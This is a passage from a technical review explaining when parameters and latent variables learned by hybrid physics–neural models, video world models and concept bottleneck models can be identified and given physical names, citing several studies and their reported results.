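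In a model of an oscillating gene circuit, a single fluorescent marker with an unknown response is enough to determine every parameter. However, the model's formula for repression, a/(1 + X₃^m), defines X₃ = 1 as the level at which production falls by half. The data therefore determine X₃ only in multiples of that level, and a biologist would still need a calibrated measurement to convert it into a number of molecules.

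### Good fits with wrong parameters

Giampiccolo, Reali and colleagues (2024), in *Robust parameter estimation and identifiability analysis with hybrid neural ordinary differential equations*, fitted hybrid models to simulated data, so they could compare the fitted parameters with the true ones. In the simplest case, the prey population y₁ grows through births and shrinks because predators, y₂, eat the prey:

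ẏ₁ = α·y₁ − β·y₁y₂

The hybrid model kept the birth term and replaced predation with a network that takes both populations as inputs. The true birth rate α was 1.3 per year. With 21 measurements of each species over five years, the model followed the data closely but estimated the birth rate as 0.80 without noise and 0.74 with 5 percent noise.

The network can add any multiple of y₁, so it can absorb any error in α. Giampiccolo and colleagues confirmed this by fixing α at 50 values between 0.013 and 3 and retraining the network each time. For values up to 2, the quality of the fit didn't depend on α.

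Requiring the learned functions to be zero whenever either species is absent could have removed the ambiguity, since predation needs both. The earlier paper by Loman and colleagues proves that with this constraint, perfect data on both species determine α. A recording of prey alone would show α directly, because they would grow at that rate. If every recording includes predators, the modeller has to extrapolate the learned function to zero predators, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that extrapolation.

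The second case is a model of programmed cell death with eight proteins and protein complexes. Giampiccolo and colleagues replaced the whole equation for one of them with a network and tried to estimate nine rates. With all eight measured, they recovered two rates to within 0.4 percent without noise and about 5 percent with noise. Most of the others were wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the network didn't cause these errors. For example, errors in k₁ and kd₁, the rates at which two proteins bind and separate, offset each other. When the researchers fixed two rates at their true values, the estimates of k₁ and three others were almost exactly right.

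They then repeated the fit with measurements of only two of the eight quantities. Three of the rates were still accurate, but k₁ became unidentifiable again, this time because the network was compensating for it. This is probably because k₁ multiplies the protein whose equation the network had replaced. Without measurements of that protein, the network can double its abundance while k₁ halves. So even in the same model, a learned parameter can match the rate it is named after in one experiment but not in another.

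### Penalise a large network

The most common defence is to add a penalty that keeps the network's contribution small, so that the physics explains as much as possible. APHYNITY, a method by Yin and co-workers, does this. As Giampiccolo and colleagues describe it, the penalty compares the size of the network's output with the size of the total rate of change. They calculated this penalty for the prey at each of the 50 birth rates. It was not smallest at the true value of 1.3, so APHYNITY would have returned a wrong birth rate.

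This happens because the penalty favors a small network. The data determine the prey's net growth, which is births minus deaths. The network is smallest when the birth term alone accounts for as much of that growth as it can, which happens when α is close to the average net growth rate per animal. That rate is below the birth rate because predators keep eating the prey. The rule would work well if predation were a small correction, but in this system predation is about as important as birth.

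The penalty has a similar effect on the house. Suppose the equation leaves out sunshine and the network takes x as its input. The penalty favors the smallest network, which leaves R at the value the engineer would have got without any network, about 5.6 K/kW in January and 10 K/kW in April, when the true value is 5. The penalty makes the split between physics and network unique, but only by defining R as the value that brings the physics alone closest to the data, much as Tuo and Wu define their best-fitting parameter. This value is the true one only if the missing heat, multiplied by x, averages to zero over the record. Giampiccolo and colleagues mention other methods that require the network's output to be uncorrelated with the physical part. For the house, this is nearly the same assumption, and an engineer would need a reason to believe it.

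Physics-integrated autoencoders, which Takeishi and Kalousis introduced in 2021, also limit the network. An autoencoder compresses each recording into a few latent numbers and reconstructs the recording from them. In the physics-integrated version, some of these numbers are physical parameters, and the reconstruction uses a physical equation, with a network to fill the gaps. Training restrains the network so that it doesn't override the equation. This can prevent the worst outcome, in which the network does all the reconstruction and the physical parameters have no effect, but it can't show how much of an effect that both the equation and the network could produce belongs to the physics.

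### Train on several systems at once

Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, tested both methods against one of their own. They simulated thousands of pendulums with damping and a periodic driving force:

acceleration = −ω² sin φ − damping + driving force

where φ is the angle and ω, which ranged from 0.785 to 3.14, sets the speed of small swings. All the hybrid models contained the ω² sin φ term and used a network for the other two. Each model had to estimate ω and three latent numbers for the network from a recording of about 2.5 seconds. Ye and colleagues then used the estimates to predict how the same pendulum would move from a different starting angle. The table gives mean squared errors.

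| | APHYNITY | Physics-integrated autoencoder | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the recording | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Predicting from a new start | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.069 |
| Physical parameter ω | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

The autoencoder reconstructed the recordings slightly better than the meta-learning model, but its predictions from a new starting point were about 25 times worse. Comparing the two models only on reconstruction would have favored the autoencoder.

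The errors in ω differ much less. They correspond to typical errors of about 0.26, 0.20 and 0.13, while always guessing the middle of the range would give a mean squared error of 0.46. So all three models learned a good deal about ω, and the poor predictions came mostly from the networks. A second test, on a double pendulum, gave a similar result. The meta-learning model again predicted much better than the others, but the mean squared errors in the strength of gravity were nearly the same, at 0.46, 0.40 and 0.39.

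Meta-learning here means that the model learns to identify a system from a few examples of its behaviour. With each recording, Ye and colleagues supply several others from the same pendulum with different starts. The damping and the driving force are the same in all of them, so the network can use the extra recordings to predict the latent numbers. A theorem that builds on work in nonlinear independent component analysis gives conditions under which this determines the network's latent numbers. For three latent numbers, the training data must contain at least seven different systems. In the experiment, the latent numbers matched the true values well from seven systems on, and the match stopped improving after about eight.

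The theorem covers only the network's latent numbers, and it determines them only up to linear mixing. Their correlation with the true damping and driving parameters was 0.99 after allowing for mixing, but 0.55 when Ye and colleagues matched each latent number with a single true parameter. Two training runs agreed with each other at 0.90, far more closely than the latent numbers matched the true parameters one to one, so a number's recurrence across runs does not justify naming it "damping". The method also requires the modeller to know which recordings belong to the same system. For videos of a real double pendulum, Ye and colleagues used the seven preceding clips.

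When the true values are unknown, they suggest testing the model's predictions from a new start instead. This can detect a network that has learned the recording rather than the system, but it can't detect every wrong parameter. For example, the house model with R = 10 and the function g(x) − x/40 predicts perfectly from any start, even though its R is wrong.

### Is the physical part identifiable in theory?

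Ye and colleagues argue that ω is identifiable. The formula for the physical part is fixed in advance, so it can't compensate for a change in ω, and the fit would change. In their view, only the network is unidentifiable in theory, and the physical parameter is estimated poorly in practice because a flexible network can overpower it during training.

The argument holds if the network stays the same while ω changes, but training adjusts both. In Ye and colleagues' equation for the pendulum, the network takes the pendulum's motion as an input, so it can produce a multiple of sin φ. If we lower ω² by 0.5 for every pendulum and add −0.5 sin φ to the network's output, the predictions stay the same. Loman and colleagues prove the same ambiguity for the mass on a spring. The good estimates of ω must therefore depend partly on information outside the recordings, probably the prior, whose mean and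 spread Ye and colleagues set from existing knowledge.

Training on many systems reduces the ambiguity but may not remove it. Suppose a hundred houses have the same C and the same learned term g(x) but different walls. The data then determine the differences between the houses, for example that one loses 0.1 kW per kelvin more than its neighbour. How much each house loses through its walls remains ambiguous, because the network can absorb the same amount of loss per kelvin in every house. Knowing R for one house would determine the loss for all of them. If the network also has a separate latent number for each house, it can absorb a different amount in each, and even the differences become ambiguous.

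Ye and colleagues are right about models whose network can't reproduce the physical term. This holds for the house model, whose network takes only sunshine as input, and for the cell-death rates, which are in equations that don't contain the network. The modeller has to check, for each parameter, whether the network can reproduce its term.

### Choose a network that the data can support

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, use identifiability as one criterion for choosing a network. They write each candidate network as a formula, so that its weights become ordinary parameters of the equation, and consider only networks with at least four measurements per parameter. They fit each candidate, use Fisher information to calculate confidence intervals for all the parameters, and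 rank the candidates by accuracy, size and interval width. They can then remove weights that are both small and poorly determined.

One test is a simulated epidemic in which the transmission rate changes over time and the modeller measures only the number of infected people. A hybrid model chosen in the usual way, by its fit, had 34 parameters. It matched the epidemic to within 1.1 percent but missed the transmission rate by 20 percent. The model chosen by the new method had eight parameters and missed the rate by 0.16 percent. The usual search had also tried a network that small but recovered the rate less accurately, so the fitting procedure mattered as well as the size.

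The choice of experiments mattered even more. With 60 measurements of one outbreak, the small model's widest confidence interval was 1,757 percent. A longer record with 80 measurements reduced it to 474 percent. Splitting the 80 measurements between two outbreaks with different starting conditions reduced it to 17 percent. The second outbreak helps in the same way as the identical house next door, since one transmission curve has to fit both outbreaks.

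A narrow interval still depends on the kind of curve the network can represent. Suppose g(x) in the house example is a single neuron of the form a·tanh(bx), which rises and then flattens. It can't reproduce −x/40 over a wide range, so R now has a unique best value and a finite confidence interval. That value is the thermal resistance only if the missing heat flow has this shape, which nobody has checked.

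Loman and Baker found a similar effect in their model of the self-activating protein. The profile likelihood appeared to put an upper limit on d, although the algebra gave no reason for one. They think their small network couldn't represent the steep functions that go with a large d. They also warn that repeated fits can agree closely even when the data don't determine the function, because the network or the training program may be unable to reach the alternatives. An engineer can test for this by refitting with a larger network. If the interval for R widens a lot, its original width came from the network's shape.

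### What the network costs

Even with these problems, a network can be better than a wrong formula. In another of Loman and Baker's tests, new infections in a simulated epidemic didn't follow the standard formula. A model that used the standard formula matched the number of infected people closely and gave a narrow interval for the recovery rate, but its best estimate of the rate was wrong and it predicted too large an outbreak. A model with a learned infection rate gave an interval that contained the true recovery rate and was hardly wider than the interval from a model with the correct formula. The model's structure helps because each new infection adds one infected person and removes one susceptible person. The network can't raise infections to offset a faster recovery rate without also using up the susceptible people sooner.

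Giampiccolo and colleagues got a similar result for a model of sugar metabolism in yeast, in which a network replaced one of seven equations. With noisy data, one rate became unidentifiable, and the errors in the others reached 53 percent. But the errors were about the same when they fitted the complete, correct equations to the same data, so the noise caused most of the error.

Replacing a formula with a network can also greatly increase uncertainty in the rest of the model. Loman and Baker simulated an insect population and replaced the formula for the death rate of larvae with a network. The egg-laying rate, the death-rate curve and the predicted number of eggs all became much less certain, even though the modellers had supplied four of the other rates.

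Building prior knowledge of the curve into the network can recover much of the loss. In a chain of four proteins, each of which represses the next, Loman and Baker measured only the last and learned the repression curve. An unrestricted network gave poor estimates of the decay rate. A network whose curve had to decrease between two known limits determined the rate almost as well as the exact curve did, and better than the correct formula with unknown coefficients. However, they set the limits to their true values, which a biologist would need separate measurements to know.

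## Judge variables learned from video and other raw observations

Unlike the hybrid models, where the modeller wrote at least part of the equations, a network trained on video often has none. Its encoder compresses each frame or short clip into a few latent variables. In many designs, a decoder turns these variables back into an image, so it acts as a learned observation map. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder can transform the variables in any way that the decoder can undo.

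### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose that each clip shows an object with position p and velocity v, which vary independently from clip to clip. In suitable units, both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives

a = (p + v)/√2, b = (v − p)/√2

The new variables are also independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the pair (a, b) has the same distribution as the pair (p, v). A decoder that receives a and b can calculate p = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2 and then draw the same clip. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a rotation like this to show that an ordinary variational autoencoder, which learns to generate data from latent variables with a fixed distribution, is not identifiable.

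Half of the variance in the learned variable a comes from velocity. When the object is at p = 1, a is 1.41 if the object moves right at speed 1 and 0 if it moves left at the same speed. An engineer might still call the variable "position" because it tends to be higher when the object is further to the right, with a correlation of 0.71. Every other angle of rotation fits the data equally well, so a second training run may return a different mixture of position and velocity.

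A rotation is one case of the matrix ambiguity of black-box linear models. A neural decoder increases the ambiguity because it can undo nonlinear distortions as well as linear mixing.

### Independence is not enough

Independent component analysis is a method for recovering independent variables from data that mix them. If the mixing is linear, it works as long as the variables are not Gaussian. In nonlinear independent component analysis, the mixing can be any invertible function, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence alone does not determine the variables in this case.

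*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about disentanglement, the aim of giving each real factor its own latent variable. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps make every new variable depend on every old one without changing the joint distribution.

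One such map works even for variables spread uniformly between 0 and 1. It converts each variable to a standard Gaussian, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts back. If position and velocity are both 0.84, they become 1 and 1, then 1.41 and 0, and finally 0.92 and 0.5. The new variables are also uniform and independent, but each mixes position with velocity.

An algorithm therefore can't distinguish the true variables from the mixed ones from the data alone, however much data it has. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem concerns arbitrary data sets. Real data may have a structure that leads some methods to the right variables, but a modeller who relies on that structure is assuming it exists and should say so.

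Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. Random starting values and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

### Side information can rule out the rotation

The latent variables become identifiable again if the experimenter also records a variable that changes their distribution. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) lists time, the history of the series and any other available information as candidates. The latent variables must be independent of one another at each value of this extra variable.

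Suppose the clips come from two rooms. In the small room, position and velocity both have a standard deviation of 1. In the large room, the standard deviation of position is 3 and that of velocity is still 1. The rotated variables a and b are independent in the small room, but their correlation in the large room is −0.8. If we know which room each clip comes from and require independence in both rooms, we can reject the rotation.

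A nonlinear decoder allows more ambiguities than rotation, so the general theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues needs more conditions. For two variables whose spreads change, it requires at least three rooms, and the spreads must not change in step. Perfect data then determine each variable, except that the variables may be reordered and each one's scale may be stretched separately. If the variables are Gaussian and only their averages differ between rooms, the data still cannot rule out the rotation.

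In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 different conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues paired each learned variable with the true variable it matched best, and the average correlation between them was above 0.95. Three kinds of autoencoder that did not use the conditions failed to recover the variables.

### Four levels of recovery

These results differ in how much they leave undetermined, and a name should not claim more than the data determine.

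| What the data determine | What can differ between two perfect models | Justified name |
|---|---|---|
| The state, up to any invertible map | mixing, bending and units | one for the whole list, such as "state of the object" |
| The state, up to a linear map | mixing and units | the same, though a weighted sum of the variables equals the position |
| Each variable, up to order and scale | which variable is which, sign and units | "relative position", once somebody has found the right variable |
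| Each variable exactly | nothing | "position in metres" |

The levels also differ in how many labeled frames it takes to recover a quantity in physical units. If an encoder returns a linear mixture of ten quantities, position is a weighted sum of the ten learned variables plus a constant, and eleven suitable frames with exactly measured positions determine the weights and the constant. If one variable is known to be position up to scale and offset, two such frames are enough. If that variable is an unknown nonlinear function of position, measured frames are needed across the whole range.

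Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024), in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, study physical parameters that stay constant during a recording. If the form of the equation is known, structural identifiability is enough to determine the parameters exactly. If the form is unknown, they are in general not identifiable. However, pairs of recordings that share some parameters, such as two wind simulations with the same layer thickness, can determine the shared group up to an invertible map. The modeller can then name the group but not the individual parameters in it.

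### Linear recovery from prediction

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn from video without a decoder. They train an encoder to give related observations, such as consecutive frames, similar or predictable latent variables. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every frame would do this perfectly, so training must also prevent this. A version called LeJEPA does so by requiring the latent variables to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

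Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this can recover the true state up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and that each one changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where z′ is the value in the next frame and ρ, which is the same for all variables, is the correlation between frames. The proof splits each learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which make up shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. Its correlation between frames is then

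w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

This sum can't exceed ρ, and it equals ρ only if the variable is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear variable has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training that makes consecutive frames as similar as possible therefore removes every nonlinearity, but it can't remove a rotation because rotations don't change the similarity.

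In simulations with up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear formula explained more than 99.9 percent of the variance in the true values (R² above 0.999).

Klindt and colleagues also prove that when a world's variables change independently with additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the variables are Gaussian. They concede that nobody can establish this from the observations alone. Many quantities with physical names clearly break the assumptions. For example, a joint angle has hard limits, and an object's position doesn't change independently of its velocity.

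A test on a simulated robot arm with two joints shows how much the data matter. When the researchers drew joint angles at random from the assumed Gaussian process, the angles explained up to 95 percent of the variance in the learned variables. That fell to at most 50 percent when the researchers kept the rendering the same but took the angles from an arm that a trained controller was steering towards goals.

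In the opposite direction, linear formulas that predicted joint angles from the learned variables still explained up to 80 percent of the variation for the first joint and 87 percent for the second, depending on the time between the paired frames. An engineer who tested only this direction would have missed much of the distortion. With consecutive frames, the formula explained 71 percent of the variation for the first joint and none for the second.

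This may be partly because the second joint moved faster than the first. If a slow Gaussian variable has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and a fast one has 0.95, the square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98. Training for similarity alone would then favor that square over the fast variable. The Gaussian requirement discourages this but may not prevent it completely.

Some uses don't need names for the individual variables. A rotation preserves distances, so a planner that moves the latent state in a straight line towards a goal finds the same path in the original and rotated variables. But a controller that has to change one quantity without changing the others needs to know how the variables correspond to those quantities.

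### From a mixture to individual variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent variable mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup can move the knife too. The method starts from a representation that is correct up to a rotation and looks for the rotation that separates the variables.

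The distribution of the latent variables contains no information about that rotation, so the method uses the pixels that each variable affects. Suppose the cup's position affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife's position affects pixels 4 to 6, for a total of six links between variables and pixels. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each variable affects all six pixels, for a total of twelve links. The method estimates how the pixels respond to small changes in the learned variables, then chooses the rotation that makes the links sparsest.

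Zheng and colleagues prove that perfect data then determine every variable up to order and sign, if two conditions hold in addition to the correct starting point. First, no two variables may affect exactly the same set of pixels. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, the lighting may affect every pixel and the cup only some. Second, the effects of different variables on a pixel must not cancel in a fixed proportion across all states. A pixel that responds linearly to two variables breaks this condition.

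The first condition may be hard to meet. If a ball can roll anywhere on a table, its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel of the table over a long video. The method could then separate the ball from other objects but not its two coordinates from each other. Choosing other observations in advance would help, such as separate readings of how far each row and column of the image is from the ball. Zheng and colleagues tested pairs of variables that affected the same observations and found that the method recovered each pair as a group but not the individual variables.

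In simulations where the condition held, the method recovered the variables nearly perfectly. For encoders trained on two sets of rendered scenes, it did as well as a rotation fitted using the true values. All the tests used simulated or rendered data. Even a perfect result would give each variable in units of its standard deviation, so the modeller would still have to find out which variable is the cup's position, whether higher means left or right, and how many centimetres one unit equals.

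### Physical constants from video

A known equation can determine more. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, study films of a system with one moving quantity z that obeys

z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0

where z′ is the velocity and z″ the acceleration. For a pendulum with small swings, γ₁ measures the damping, and γ₀ is the strength of gravity divided by the length. An encoder turns each frame into a single number ẑ, and training makes these numbers obey an equation of the same form, with fitted constants η₁ and η₀.

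If the frames depend only on z, then ẑ is an unknown function f(z), which Wang and colleagues assume is smooth.

1. Differentiate ẑ = f(z) twice, writing v for the velocity z′. This gives ẑ′ = f′(z)·v and ẑ″ = f″(z)·v² + f′(z)·z″.
2. Replace z″ with −γ₁v − γ₀z and substitute everything into the fitted equation: f″(z)·v² + (η₁ − γ₁)·f′(z)·v + η₀f(z) − γ₀z·f′(z) = 0.
3. Hold z fixed. The result is a quadratic equation in v, which can have three different solutions only if all its coefficients are zero.

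If the object passes the same positions at three different velocities, then f″ must be zero, so f is a straight line, and η₁ = γ₁ and η₀ = γ₀. The constants are exact and have physical units because the frame rate sets the scale of time. The learned position is only proportional to the true one because nothing in the film sets the scale of length. We can therefore call a learned constant a "damping rate in 1/s", but we can call the learned position only a "relative position".

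An underdamped pendulum, whose swings slowly shrink, passes the same point at a different velocity each time. A single clip of two full swings is always enough, and a shorter one may be. A heavily damped pendulum returns to rest without swinging and passes any point at most twice, so the experimenter needs three recordings in which the pendulum passes the same positions at different velocities.

Without damping, the pendulum passes each point at only two velocities, one in each direction. The encoder could then output the square of the position minus a constant. This output oscillates at twice the pendulum's frequency and obeys the same kind of equation, but with γ₀ four times too large, so the pendulum would appear to have a quarter of its true length.

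In simulations, one underdamped clip gave estimates of 4.004 and 0.080 for constants whose true values were 4.002 and 0.08. For a critically damped system with both constants equal to 4, three recordings that met the velocity condition gave estimates of 4.02 and 4.04, while three that didn't gave 2.35 and 2.76.

Wang and colleagues also used films of real pendulums with three known lengths and compared their estimates with published results for three other methods. LPFV also works without a decoder, while PAIG and NIRPI are designed to reproduce the video frames. The table gives average estimates in metres.

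| True length | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.60 |
| LPFV | 0.51 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| NIRPI | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| PAIG | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

PAIG estimates about the same length for every pendulum. Someone who tested it only on the 0.90-metre pendulum would have concluded that it measures length fairly well.

The estimates by Wang and colleagues follow the true length but are 7 to 11 percent too high, and they vary by no more than about 1 percent between clips. An error this consistent suggests a flaw in the equation or the measurements rather than noise. For example, wide swings take longer than the equation predicts, which would make the string appear longer.

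The proof also assumes that a frame's appearance depends only on the object's position. In simulations, the method still worked with mild background noise and camera shake, but strong changes over time, such as in the lighting, could make it fail.

### State labels as anchors

Most scenes are too complicated for one short equation, so engineers often use measured states as anchors instead. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, apply this to world models, which predict what a robot or vehicle will observe next. They call a world model physically interpretable if some translation τ turns its latent state z into the physical state and satisfies

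τ(model step(z)) = physical step(τ(z))

Translating the state and then applying the laws of physics gives the same result as running the model for one step and then translating.

This definition allows mixed variables. The rotated pair a and b can satisfy it, because p = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2 form a valid translation. So a model can be physically interpretable in this sense even if no single variable represents position. The modeller has to find the translation, or use labels in training to make it trivial.

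The simplest anchor is an exact label. For each labelled frame, training adds a penalty for the difference between the first latent variable and the measured position. Peper and colleagues also allow intervals. If we know that the position is between 0.5 and 1.5 in the two earlier clips with p = 1, the rotated variable a falls outside that interval in the second clip, where a = 0. An interval from −3 to 3 would be almost useless, because a stays within it 99.7 percent of the time.

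Another option is a penalty on sudden changes in velocity. This can clean up noisy position labels, but it can't replace them, because a mixture of two smooth variables is smooth too.

A known change to the image can also anchor a learned variable. Peper and colleagues shifted the spacecraft in images from a simulated moon landing and required the latent state to shift by a matching amount. This fixes the direction and scale of the position variable, though not its zero point. They tested this and other kinds of supervision on the moon landing and on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Predictions of the physical state improved, although the shifts helped less with the cart. When only positions and angles had labels, also training on velocities calculated from successive labels improved the predictions further.

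### What a correlation of 0.98 means

In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what such labels add for a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. They first trained a JEPA world model only to predict future latent states from camera images and the robot's actions. They then froze the encoder, trained small models called probes to predict named quantities from its latent variables, and tested them on episodes the probes had not seen.

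The probes could barely recover the gripper's orientation, and their output had a correlation of at most 0.11 with the true angle, even for a version of the model that also learned to predict the robot's actions. Yan and colleagues then trained a new model with the same architecture and two extra tasks, which were to estimate the robot's physical state from each latent state and the change in joint angles between two latent states. With this training, which they call grounding, the correlation for orientation rose to 0.98.

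However, the physical state used as a training label included the gripper's pose, and thus its orientation. The figure of 0.98 shows that the images contain enough information to determine the orientation, and that the encoder learned to extract it, even from new episodes of the same simulation. It doesn't show that a model discovers orientation by learning to predict. The training is better described as calibrating a camera-based angle sensor. The sensor's output can correctly be called orientation, but it inherits any error in the labels and may be wrong with a different camera or robot.

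An experiment by Yan and colleagues supports this reading. When they removed the state labels but kept the task on joint-angle changes, the average correlation for the robot's state fell from 0.94 to 0.69, about the same as the 0.68 for the model trained only to predict.

Quantities without a label of their own are a harder test. The correlation for the gripper's velocity rose from 0.44 to 0.69 with a linear probe, although no training label contained it. This is not an independent discovery, because the gripper's state was a label and velocity is the change in that state.

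Grounding also raised the model's average success rate in three tasks on a real two-armed robot from 60 to 79 percent. That is a good reason to use the labels, but an engineer who wants to trust the name "orientation" needs to test whether the variable matches the actual angle.

### Name only what stays the same

Sometimes neither labels nor a known equation can determine a single value for a physical quantity. For example, a heavy quadcopter with strong motors can fly exactly like a light one with weak motors. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, studied a flight controller that compresses its recent motion into eight latent numbers. They trained a second network to turn these numbers into many possible sets of 19 physical parameters, including mass and motor strength, without trying to name each number.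 Simulating these sets under random forces closely predicted how far the craft would drift sideways, and an engineer can use such a prediction without knowing the true mass.

We can also name a relation between latent states, such as the distance between them. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained the same kind of model several times on measurements of gene activity in cells. Each model found similar clusters of cell types, but the straight-line distances between clusters changed considerably from run to run, so a biologist who read those distances as degrees of relatedness would have got a different answer each time.

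One proposal is to measure the distance between two latent points through the decoder. Decoding every point on a path between them gives a path in the data, and the distance is the length of the shortest such decoded path.

For example, one model may place three cells at 1, 2 and 3, and an equivalent model may place them at 1, 4 and 9. The straight-line distances between neighbours are 1 and 1 in the first model and 3 and 5 in the second. But the second decoder has to take the square root of each value to produce the same data, so the decoded distances are 1 and 1 in both.

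Syrota and colleagues prove that angles and volumes measured in this way are also identifiable, even if the latent variables are determined only up to an invertible map. The decoder must be smooth, map different latent points to different data, and have a nonzero derivative in every latent direction. Ordinary variational autoencoders can violate the second condition, but in experiments with them the method still made distances more reliable.

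The modeller still chooses how to measure length in the data, and the variable's name should include that choice. If length is the total change in brightness over all pixels, a moving shadow can cover a greater distance than a moving cup. "Distance in gene activity" is a fair name for the biologist's result, but "evolutionary distance" would need evidence from outside the model.

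## Judge variables trained to match human labels

People can directly tie a variable to the property it is supposed to represent by labelling training examples with that property. The best-known models of this kind are concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wings", and then use only these predictions to decide. Designers call them interpretable by design because a user can read the list to see what a decision is based on, and can change an entry to see how the decision changes.

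*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. The designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty for the difference between each unit's value and its label. The layers up to that point form the concept predictor, which turns an image into concept scores, and the later layers form the decider, which turns the scores into an answer. The paper compares three ways of training the two parts.

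- Independent training fits the concept predictor to the concept labels, and the decider to the true concepts. The decider receives predicted scores only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the concept predictor first and then fits the decider to its scores.
- Joint training fits both parts at once. It minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ puts accurate answers ahead of accurate concepts.

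"Concept Bottleneck Models" reports tests on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts. On the x-rays, all three versions of the bottleneck model graded arthritis about as well as a standard network. On the birds, the joint version misidentified 19.9 percent of the photographs, the independent version 24.0 percent and a standard network 17.5 percent. The bottleneck models got about 97 percent of the bird concepts right.

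### A score can carry more than its name

A concept label is yes or no, but a concept score can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model has to identify crows using only the concept "black wings". Half the birds have black wings, and half of those are crows. A model given only the true yes-or-no label for each bird can classify at most 75 percent of the birds correctly.

Joint training can get around this limit. The concept predictor may give crows a score of 0.95, other black-winged birds 0.90 and all remaining birds 0.05. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the decider can use the unrounded scores to identify every crow. Researchers call this leakage, because the score contains information about the species beyond whether the bird has black wings. If a user enters exactly 1 for every black-winged bird, that information disappears and the accuracy drops to 75 percent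 at best.

Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed all fours and fives from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no" and was useless for the task. The model was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A score for "is a four" depends on how much a digit resembles a four, which helps to identify the other digits.

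Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained x-ray models with one of the ten concepts at a time (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). A decider that received the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The joint model's error was 0.44 to 0.50 with any single concept and 0.42 with all ten. The single unit evidently carried a general estimate of the arthritis grade, not only the concept it was named after.

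### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much more a score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

leakage = max(0, I(score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)) / H(answer)

Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information I is how much of that uncertainty the score or the concept removes. In the crow example, the true state of the wings removes 38 percent of the uncertainty and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure compares how much the scores reveal about one another with how much the true concepts reveal about one another.

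Accuracy can't replace these measures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both got essentially every concept and answer right. When the true concepts replaced their concept scores, the λ = 0.1 model kept its full accuracy, but the λ = 0.01 model lost 67 percentage points.

They also identified four causes of leakage: a small λ, scores that can hold more detail than the labels, a decider too simple for the task, and missing concepts. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Independently trained models that round their scores to yes or no showed almost no leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more information about the data than expected.

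*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested four current designs on drawings of robots whose type depends on known body parts. The table gives the accuracy of two of these designs before and after the researchers replaced every uncertain concept score with its correct value. The embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88 percent accuracy.

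| Source of the concepts | Standard, before | Standard, after | Embedding, before | Embedding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| What annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| The same list, labelled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |

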